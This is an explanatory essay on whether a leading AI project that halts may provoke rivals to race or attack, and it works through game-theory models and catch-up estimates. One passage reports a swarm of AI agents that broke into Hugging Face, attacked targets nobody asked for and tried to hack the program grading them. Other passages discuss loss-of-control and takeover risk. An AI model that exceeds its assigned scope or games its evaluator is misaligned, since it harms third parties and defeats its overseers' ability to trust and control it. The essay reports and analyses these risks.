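# Why a leading AI project that halts may provoke rivals to race or attack

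## What halting an AI project means and why it might backfire

Halting an AI project means stopping the work that makes its most capable systems more capable. Since 2023 researchers, and more recently the heads of some AI companies, have proposed that the most advanced projects halt or slow down so that safety work can catch up. Critics often reply that one project halting alone does not stop the technology. They argue that the halt could make the world more dangerous, because rivals may start a crash program, a sudden concentration of money, people and equipment, to overtake the halted project, or may attack it because they do not believe it has stopped. Others think the rivalry itself is the main danger and that somebody has to stop first.

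In this debate, the frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work to surpass them. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI systems. Anthropic, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. The leader is the project or country with the most capable AI, and the follower is the one behind it.

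Both companies and governments are competing to lead in AI. The best-known American companies at the frontier are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the gap with models that often cost far less, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The competing governments are those of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States leads China by a few months in research and several years in compute. The United States also restricts the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States, as Axios reported in *Behind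 the Curtain* (2026).

### Halting, pacing, delaying a release and going silent

A company that halts an AI project stops the research and training that would produce more capable models. It can still sell access to its current models and continue safety research on them.

Pacing is milder than halting. Parrack, of the research organization Forethought, defines it as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute companies use for it, while they continue to put AI to use. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls the term vague because it covers so much. One proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a significantly more capable new model must not be used to help improve its successors. Another measure is to delay a single large training run by six weeks while other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting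 to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates for both from a model that his group, the AI Futures Project, built to forecast AI progress. The waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if every improved model had to observe it. The six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Both figures are medians of wide ranges.

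Delaying a release is different again, because the more capable system already exists. Customers cannot use it, but its developer can, including for research on the next system. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model in September 2026 over safety concerns. Rivals cannot tell from a cancelled release whether the developer's research has slowed, so a rival who watches only product launches could think the developer's lead is shrinking when it is growing.

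Finally, a project can go silent, publishing no papers and announcing no models while it keeps working at full speed. To an outsider without access to its data centers or staff, this looks much the same as a halt. A suspicious rival may also mistake a real halt for secrecy, since a halted project has nothing new to announce. Verification, meaning the ways parties check that the others are doing what they promised, is therefore important.

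### Why a lead in AI might be worth so much

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. Far more capable AI might confer one because it is software, so whoever has a system that can do the work of a skilled researcher, engineer or hacker can run as many copies as the available chips allow. A country could then use a vast AI workforce to design weapons, find flaws in enemy networks and run its economy. Parrack estimates that even at equal capability, a country with nine times its rival's compute could deploy about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several AI defenders against every AI attacker. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) describes a decisive advantage as one country's AI being able to attack the other's weapons and infrastructure while the other's systems can't detect the attack, counter it or recover. He argues that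 a higher place on a leaderboard doesn't prove that a country can do this. If the first country to gain such an advantage could also disable its rivals' AI projects, they might never catch up.

AI that helps to build AI could make a small lead grow. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. Suppose two projects each advance one step a month until they reach step ten, where AI doubles the speed of their research. If the leader is at step ten and the follower is at step seven, the follower needs three months to reach step ten. The leader covers six steps in that time, so the gap grows from three steps to six. If step sixteen doubles the speed again, the gap is twelve steps after another three months. The lag stays at three months throughout, because the follower reaches each of these milestones three months after the leader. More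 compute can add to the effect, since it can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. But research does not divide perfectly among many workers, and Parrack estimates that a company with 3.5 times its rival's compute would do research about 1.9 times as fast. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of IFP describe the frontier companies as racing to automate their own research. IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress toward that goal but says that how far such automation would speed up AI as a whole is much less well understood.

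### The argument that a halt backfires

The case against halting alone has four steps and a conclusion:

1. Rivals cannot accept the advantage that the technology would give its first holder.
2. A follower can catch a leader that has halted.
3. Rivals cannot confirm that the halt is real or that it will last.
4. So rivals gain by racing or by attacking.

Therefore a halt by one party may not stop development, and may make it more dangerous.

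The fourth step depends on the other three, and a follower can reach it whether or not it believes the leader has halted. If it believes in the halt, it sees a chance to win the prize through a determined effort while the leader stands still. A follower that does not believe in the halt sees a threat, because the leader may still be working in secret or may restart as soon as anyone gets close. It might then race to avoid losing, or sabotage the leader's data centers before the secret work succeeds. A follower does not need to know whether the halt is real, because it has a reason to act either way.

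The conclusion that a halt may backfire contains two claims, and a person can accept the first without the second. The weaker claim is that development continues elsewhere, so the halt adds little safety. The stronger claim is that the halt leaves the world worse off than if the leader had continued. That could happen because a less careful project takes the lead, because a crash program skips tests that the old leader would have run, or because rivals' suspicion leads them to attack.

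A company that halts an AI project has less at stake than a state that does. It risks losing customers, investors and staff to competitors, who have every reason to take them but are very unlikely to bomb its data centers. The argument that halting may provoke an attack therefore applies mostly to states.

The argument that halting might backfire is about a halt by one party. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi presses Amodei on this point, arguing that if he worries that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first, he should say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone.

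Versions of the argument were common in American politics well before 2026. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Wang and other technology executives promoted that view, and notes that the view served their interests.

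### The argument that the race is the danger

The opposing argument starts from the same rivalry. A project that fears being overtaken has less time to test its systems and a constant reason to put off any safeguard that would slow it down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the present contest, in which a few unregulated companies compete for market share and investors' money, a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. If the winner cannot control what it has built, it gains nothing from winning and suffers along with the losers. A careful project does not escape the problem by staying ahead, because its rivals cite its speed as the reason for their own.

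Racing can also provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*. It warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI with general human-level ability, Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, strike at American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. On this account, a leader that refuses to halt invites preventive attack, which is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Continuing to race may therefore lead to war, which the lead was supposed to deter, as well as to the loss of control that a halt was supposed to prevent.

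Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the case for staying ahead. Its proponents warn that advanced AI may escape human control but assume, when discussing China, that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. He does not think the United States can simply stop while China continues, but he objects that nobody has said what winning would consist of.

Lifland goes further and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, both to buy time and to signal seriousness to China, followed by a very determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks development should resume only if that attempt failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. He also thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, and no American lead is that long, so he sees the short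 lead as a reason to seek an agreement.

### Amodei's essay and Trump's refusal

People were making both arguments in the autumn of 2026. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, and it was unclear what people would do with the extra time. He wrote that by 2026 two things had changed his mind.

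One was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own next generation, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought that spending an extra year or two on making models safe before they reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

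His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies admit outside evaluators who check from within whether they keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

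Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that the possible agreements under the third step range from bans on particular dangerous uses of AI to limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the overall rate of progress would be much harder because the temptation to break it could be enormous. He wants any deal either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that a violation would not give one side an overwhelming military advantage.

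Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argues that development within democracies can slow only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". If the follower keeps a steady pace, a leader that is six months ahead could halt for six months or run at half speed for a year before the two sides were level. A longer lead allows more caution, which is why the same essay that asks for a slowdown also asks for strict controls on the sale of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and for measures against smuggling and the theft of models. Amodei believes that these steps could widen the lead over the next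 three to five years.

So he shares the fear behind the argument against halting, but he treats it as a reason to limit how much AI development slows, not as a reason to avoid slowing at all, as others do. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed otherwise.

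Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the September essay. Trump rejected it within days. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters in Ireland, and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that some guardrails were possible, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. He was harsher on social media. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that China would gain most from an American slowdown. He called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), which also quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's complaint of "fearmongering".

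Trump did not accept the danger that Amodei described, either. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he told a Los Angeles conference by telephone, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer ones. Sacks wrote that if the unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, the companies should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

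## When racing is the rational choice

Sacks told companies that fear their own models to stop without asking anyone's permission. That is good advice if stopping is their best choice whatever their rivals do. If stopping makes sense only when rivals stop too, a company or government has good reason to want an agreement first. If it would gain by racing even against rivals who had stopped, a promise alone will not stop it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each of these situations. Much of the argument about halting AI is about which model fits.

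### Three games

The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the best-known of these models, the prisoner's dilemma, to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who developed it at the same research organization in 1950. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Two states in this position would prefer a joint halt to a joint race, but each would most like to race while the other halts. A promise to halt does not help, because each state would want to break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

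The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases a hare goes hungry. Here each state prefers a joint halt to any other outcome, even racing alone, but fears halting alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both halt and one where both race. In each, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Some writers call this a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

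In the remaining game, halting is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Even a state that knew its rival would race would still halt, because joining in would add more danger than the chance of winning was worth.

An example with two states shows how little separates the three. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a state and losing it 0. A joint halt is worth 5 to each, and a catastrophe costs each of them 20. If both race, there is a catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise each wins half the time. If only one races, there is a catastrophe with probability q, and otherwise the racer wins. A state can then expect:

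- 10(1 − q) − 20q, or 10 − 30q, if it races while its rival halts
- −20q if it halts while its rival races
- 5(1 − p) − 20p, or 5 − 25p, if both race

| | q = 0.1, p = 0.2 | q = 0.2, p = 0.3 | q = 0.2, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race while the rival halts | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Both halt | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Halt while the rival races | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Halting is dominant |

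In the left-hand column, a state does better by racing whether its rival halts (7 versus 5) or races (0 versus −2). In the middle column, it does better by halting if its rival halts (5 versus 4) but by racing if its rival races (−2.5 versus −4). In the right-hand column, it does better by halting in either case.

More generally, a state does better to race against a halted rival if q is below 1/6, and to race against a racing rival if p is below 0.2 + 0.8q. In a fourth combination of these conditions, such as q = 0.1 and p = 0.3, each state wants to race if the other halts and to halt if the other races. This is the game of chicken, in which a state that halts first gives its rival a reason to race.

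The second condition also shows that halting alone is rational only if the state's own racing would noticeably increase the danger. If p equals q, so that one racer creates as much danger as two, a state whose rival is racing always does better to race too, because staying out would leave its risk unchanged and give up its chance of winning.

### What the disagreements are about

People who argue about halting AI rarely mention p and q, but many of their disagreements are about those numbers. When Trump says that robots will not take over the world, he is in effect putting both close to zero. If q is 0.02 and p is 0.05, racing alone is worth 9.4, and the game is clearly a prisoner's dilemma. Karpf's complaint about unregulated competition implies that p is much higher than q. Expert opinion does not settle the disagreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum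 and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such AI might not succeed in gaining power.

People also disagree about the value of losing, which is very low for anyone who shares Amodei's fear of authoritarian domination. Suppose losing is worth −10 instead of 0. In the right-hand column of the table, halting alone is then worth −12 and a joint race −8, so the state would race if its rival raced, and the game is a stag hunt again. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe, at −20, a state does better to race against a racing rival whenever p is below 1. Someone who expects a rival's AI to benefit everyone would assign a higher value to losing and find halting alone easier to accept.

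A state that shares Amodei's belief that the rival would be more reckless assigns a lower q to itself than to its rival. If those values are 0.1 and 0.3, racing alone brings 7 and halting alone brings −6, which is worse than a joint race with p as high as 0.4. The belief that one's own side is more careful is therefore a reason to race whatever the rival does, and if both sides hold it, both will race.

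### How competition changes the danger

The example takes the danger as given, but several models derive it from how much safety the competitors are willing to give up. The earliest appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). According to Abraham and colleagues, the paper examines how competing teams' research capability, the enmity between them, and what they know about each other affect the precautions they take. Enmity means how much a team minds another one winning. Precautions slow teams down, and teams under pressure skimp on them.

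One of its less obvious results is that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an information hazard. For example, a team that knows its rival is slightly ahead also knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front, and the rival can work this out and cut too. If a team has no idea where its rival stands, cutting safety adds a definite risk for a gain that might never come.

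A public halt reveals how far the leader has got, which tells the follower exactly what level it has to beat. Information about intentions can instead make a joint halt possible, because in a stag hunt each side needs to know that the other has really stopped. Inspectors who confirm that a project has stopped may also reveal how far it had got, so verification could both enable a joint halt and show the follower what level to beat.

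*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines the role of information, and Abraham and colleagues list it among studies of what can promote cooperation in a race. Roussel and colleagues cite it alongside *Racing to the Precipice* for the claims that competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level, and that a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for a joint pause. If the first claim is right, a leader that halts and lets its rival draw level moves both into the most dangerous part of the race.

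*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that two states competing to deploy a risky technology may risk a disaster even when both consider it worse than losing. In the paper's model, the states learn more about the technology over time. At any point, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it has learned enough, it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk of disaster.

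The most dangerous competitor in this model is often a capable follower that is somewhat behind. Its technology has a decent chance of working, but it can win only by deploying that technology before understanding it. A follower that is hopelessly far behind gives up, while one that has caught up can wait or use the safer version. When a follower is likely to take the risk, the leader may take more risks too, partly to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster.

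Under certain conditions, the result depends on enmity multiplied by what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance, roughly the chance that the less advanced technology works. When this product is low, nobody deploys the technology until it is safe. At middling values, a tied race is riskier than one with a clear leader, while at high values the race with a clear leader is riskier. More enmity never lowers the risk in this model. If a leader lets its rival catch up, the risk could therefore rise or fall, and it might fall if the rival is both hostile and capable.

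This model is hard to apply to a halt, though, because a state that waits in it keeps learning, which makes waiting worthwhile. Such a state resembles a project that continues its research but holds back its releases. A leader that halted its research would stop learning and lose much of the reason to wait.

In the same model, safety research can make a disaster more likely overall. With enmity set at 0.3, both states use the most powerful version of the technology at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Above 17 percent, the follower holds back while it is behind, and above about 20 percent, an even more cautious outcome becomes possible. An improvement that lowers the risk from just above one of these thresholds to just below it can therefore increase the overall danger, because the states become less cautious. The table above has a similar pattern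 when read from right to left. As the technology gets safer, the states go from halting, which is worth 5 to each, to racing, which is worth 0. A halt meant to allow time for safety research could have the same effect if the research made the technology only somewhat safer and reassured rivals enough to race.

### RAND's choice to accelerate

Abraham and colleagues study a simpler choice. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important tasks. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives B from adopting it later. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the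 risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The extra chance is worth the cost if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the left side is 3. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when c is 2 and a stag hunt when c is 4.

However large c becomes, a country never does better by keeping to the baseline pace when its rival accelerates. Both countries bear c either way, so the cautious one only lowers its chance of coming first. This is the case in which p equals q, and it follows from the assumption that a single accelerating country creates all of the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. Because the assumption determines the answer, the model is a poor guide to whether a state should ever hold back alone. Holding back in the model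 is also closer to pacing than to halting, since one of the countries gets AGI even if both keep to the baseline pace.

In a second version, the countries choose a pace and stick to it for as many rounds as it takes, earning something from ordinary AI progress along the way. Let r be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and d the extra amount that a country earns per round by keeping to the baseline pace instead of accelerating alone. Restraint is then stable if

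[(1 − r) / r] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < d.

With the same numbers and c at 2, the second bracket is 1. Then d has to be more than about 0.11 if there is a 90 percent chance that AGI will not arrive this round, and more than 1 if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint is easier while AGI still seems far off, which is a reason to seek an agreement early.

It isn't clear, however, that d is positive, because a country that accelerates alone would probably have better AI to sell and use before AGI arrives. The RAND group also considers an agreement under which both countries accelerate forever once either has done so. If AGI is distant enough, this threat can deter acceleration as long as joint restraint benefits both countries more than a joint race in the meantime. But the threat depends on verification, because a country can punish only the acceleration it detects.

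### A moratorium out of self-interest

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state can be ahead of the other. They also let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the benefit of winning, which *Racing to the Precipice* did not. The prize is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. Based on surveys of researchers, they assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no such risk of its own.

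Pausing slows a state down, but it stays in the running. Even if both pause, one of them eventually wins, safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C. Write s for the safety level of a racing state, which is 0.85, and L for a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. B measures the boost from racing and equals (1 − s)/σ, where a larger σ makes the contest less predictable. A state does better to pause against a pausing rival if

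C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1,

and against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1.

With a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1) and a fairly predictable contest (σ = 0.1), the formulas give these thresholds:

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state in a level contest | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always | C above 1.4 |
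| Follower with a 12% chance of winning | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Depending on C, the two states may both race, both pause, or face a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues call a fourth possibility Subversion. Suppose C is 2, as in the worked example, so a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good. If the states are evenly matched, they face a stag hunt. But a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning would pause whatever its rival did, and the follower would respond by racing, as critics of a one-sided halt predict.

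The leader's decision to pause is easier to defend than its critics suggest, because the pause makes both sides safer even though the follower exploits it. By racing against a paused leader, the follower raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Only the follower's victory can now lead to catastrophe, and the chance that it does is 15 percent. The overall risk is therefore 15 percent of 38 percent, or slightly under 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced.

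If the leader instead halted completely, the follower would eventually win. The risk would return to 15 percent if the follower kept racing, but it would have no reason to race with nobody left to beat, unless it feared that the leader was still working in secret or would soon start again. In this model, the harm done by a complete halt therefore depends on whether the follower believes the halt is real and will last.

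There is more room for a joint pause when winning matters less or the outcome is harder to predict. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds for a level contest fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one of the states always wins, so σ measures how much the winner depends on luck. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible might have a different effect.

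Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would be very harmful. They cite polls, the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the national safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern spread, but not that it spread to the people who would have to order a halt, and Trump's response to Amodei suggests it did not. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that political competition within a country can override its long-term interest.

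### The Manhattan Trap

The models so far concern how dangerous a race would have to be before states preferred to stop. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing has already accepted that the danger is severe. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the crash program that built the first atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar program for AGI its top recommendation (AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*).

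The case for such a program assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three consequences from them.

Racing to build superintelligence could provoke a war, because a rival that understood its importance would have reason to attack before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid this if the rival had not noticed that importance, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, which is hard when the project needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Successful spying would let the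 follower keep up by stealing the leader's results, while failed spying would give it more reason to attack.

Another consequence is loss of control. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden leap would also leave its makers the least time to learn how to control the system. Few things would be worse to lose control of than a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces.

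The few people in charge of the winning AI would also have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, courts and legislature as over foreign enemies. A race to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States, even if the technology worked perfectly.

This argument is strong because advocates of racing cannot easily claim a bigger prize without also accepting a higher p and q, through the risks of both war and loss of control. Those risks also lower the value of winning. In the left-hand column of the worked example, if winning is worth 7 instead of 10, racing alone brings 4.3, which is less than the 5 from a joint halt. That turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma and would halt if they could verify that others had done so.

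The small payoff table that illustrates this doesn't quite match the text. Read in the usual order, it gives a state a payoff of 2 for cooperating while its rival defects and only 1 if both defect, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival did. Swapping the payoffs for the two outcomes in which only one state defects produces the game the text describes.

A more serious problem is that they show only that a decisive advantage raises the danger, not how high it is. They take no position on how likely loss of control would be, and in one of their own examples a state races rationally. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that brought the chance of China building below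 10 percent would reverse the decision, which supports their case for verification. Without such an agreement, racing can be rational even when everybody admits the danger.

### A government that thinks catastrophe unlikely

Trump accepts that advanced AI would bring great power but rejects the danger of losing control of it, so his position avoids the contradiction that Bauschard finds in the case for staying ahead. A government can coherently believe that advanced AI would overpower its enemies and stay as obedient as any other weapon. That belief may be badly wrong, but the Manhattan Trap does not disprove it, because that would require evidence about how controllable such systems are.

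The argument about war is harder for such a government to dismiss, because it depends on what the rival fears. If the government tells the world that whoever wins AI wins, its rival will probably believe it. Under the earlier low estimates, with q at 0.02, the government would have to see almost 15 percentage points more risk to prefer a joint halt to racing alone. A serious chance of a catastrophic war could add that much.

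Rendall and colleagues see some merit in the objection that nobody will attack a nuclear power over a computing project. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over activity that looks harmless, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. That complacency makes a preventive attack less likely, but it would also leave governments unprepared for AI that escaped control. Rendall and colleagues add that governments might abandon their restraint if they saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

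A government might also want AI for its economic and military uses without expecting a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman describe this as the dominant view in American politics. They distinguish it from a race to superintelligence and do not argue against it. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But the leading projects belong to companies whose newest models are both commercial products and steps toward the next generation, so a rival could easily mistake one aim for the other.

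One government that doesn't fear catastrophe may be enough to keep a race going. The RAND model assumes that both countries see the same risks, but if only one fears catastrophe, the other races whatever happens. If the fearful country is in a stag hunt, it races too, because it expects its rival to. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American determination to win could provoke China into racing.

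Convincing a doubtful government that the race is dangerous might not stop it from racing, either. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers, and he went ahead with the confrontation. Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as a sign that states may risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. A government that considers defeat no better than catastrophe will keep racing as long as its rival does, however dangerous it thinks the race is. It might accept a joint halt, but only if it were confident that the other side had stopped.

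## How long a halted leader stays ahead

Racing a halted leader makes sense only for a rival that can catch it. Amodei treats a lead as time that a slowdown can use up, which is right if the follower keeps its present speed after the leader stops. But some of that speed may come from copying the leader, and the follower would soon run out of new work to copy.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The capability gap is the difference between two projects' systems on some scale of performance. The lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader halted.

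Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. It found that since January 2026 the open models had trailed by an average of eight points on its capability index, a lag of four months. Neither figure measures how long the open models would take to catch up if the closed ones stopped improving.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the lag backward-looking and the catch-up time forward-looking. Estimating a catch-up time requires guessing how the follower's compute and talent will grow and how much AI will speed up its research, so published figures for how far China trails the United States are usually lags.

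### Gan's model of a follower

A model by the economist Li Gan connects the lag to the catch-up time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. In the simplest version,

follower's progress per month = a + δG,

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes.

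Suppose a halted leader is 6 points ahead and the follower at first gains 1 point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, adding 0.4 points a month when the gap is 3 points and 0.13 when it is 1 point. After six months the follower is still almost 2 points behind, and it needs about 12 months to draw level, compared with six if it had kept its initial speed.

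In general, if G₀ is the gap when the leader halts,

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a).

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the catch-up time is the lag multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, where u = δG₀/a. In the example, u is 4, so the catch-up time is about twice the lag. Without diffusion, the catch-up time equals the lag.

Gan's full equation lets the follower's own research speed up:

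dF_B/dt = a_B × exp(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0).

Here F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The factor exp(γt) represents growing compute, and φ represents the help that better AI gives to research. The last term falls to zero if the follower overtakes the leader, because the follower then has nobody to learn from.

In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute. The follower starts six months behind. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after 12 months.

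Gan assumes, rather than finds, that a rival six months behind a halted leader would need 12 months to catch up. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, then calculated that they would be consistent if diffusion's share were 81 percent. Nobody has measured that share. With the catch-up time still at 12 months, the simple formula would put it at 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's abilities.

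What the model does show is how much the answer depends on the follower's own research. Each of these followers is six months behind when the leader halts:

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Speed of own research compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

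The follower in the bottom row catches up in less time than its lag because it has as much compute as the leader, and more than the leader had when it made the same progress.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research goes only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, and Chinese companies have more compute than that. With a sixteenth of the leader's compute, a follower's own research would run at 25 percent of the leader's speed, and it would catch up in a little over nine months. With two-sevenths, its research would run at about 53 percent, and it would catch up in around seven months. A halted leader probably stays ahead for longer than the lag suggests, but with a six-month lag it may well stay ahead for less than a year.

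### A leader that only slows down

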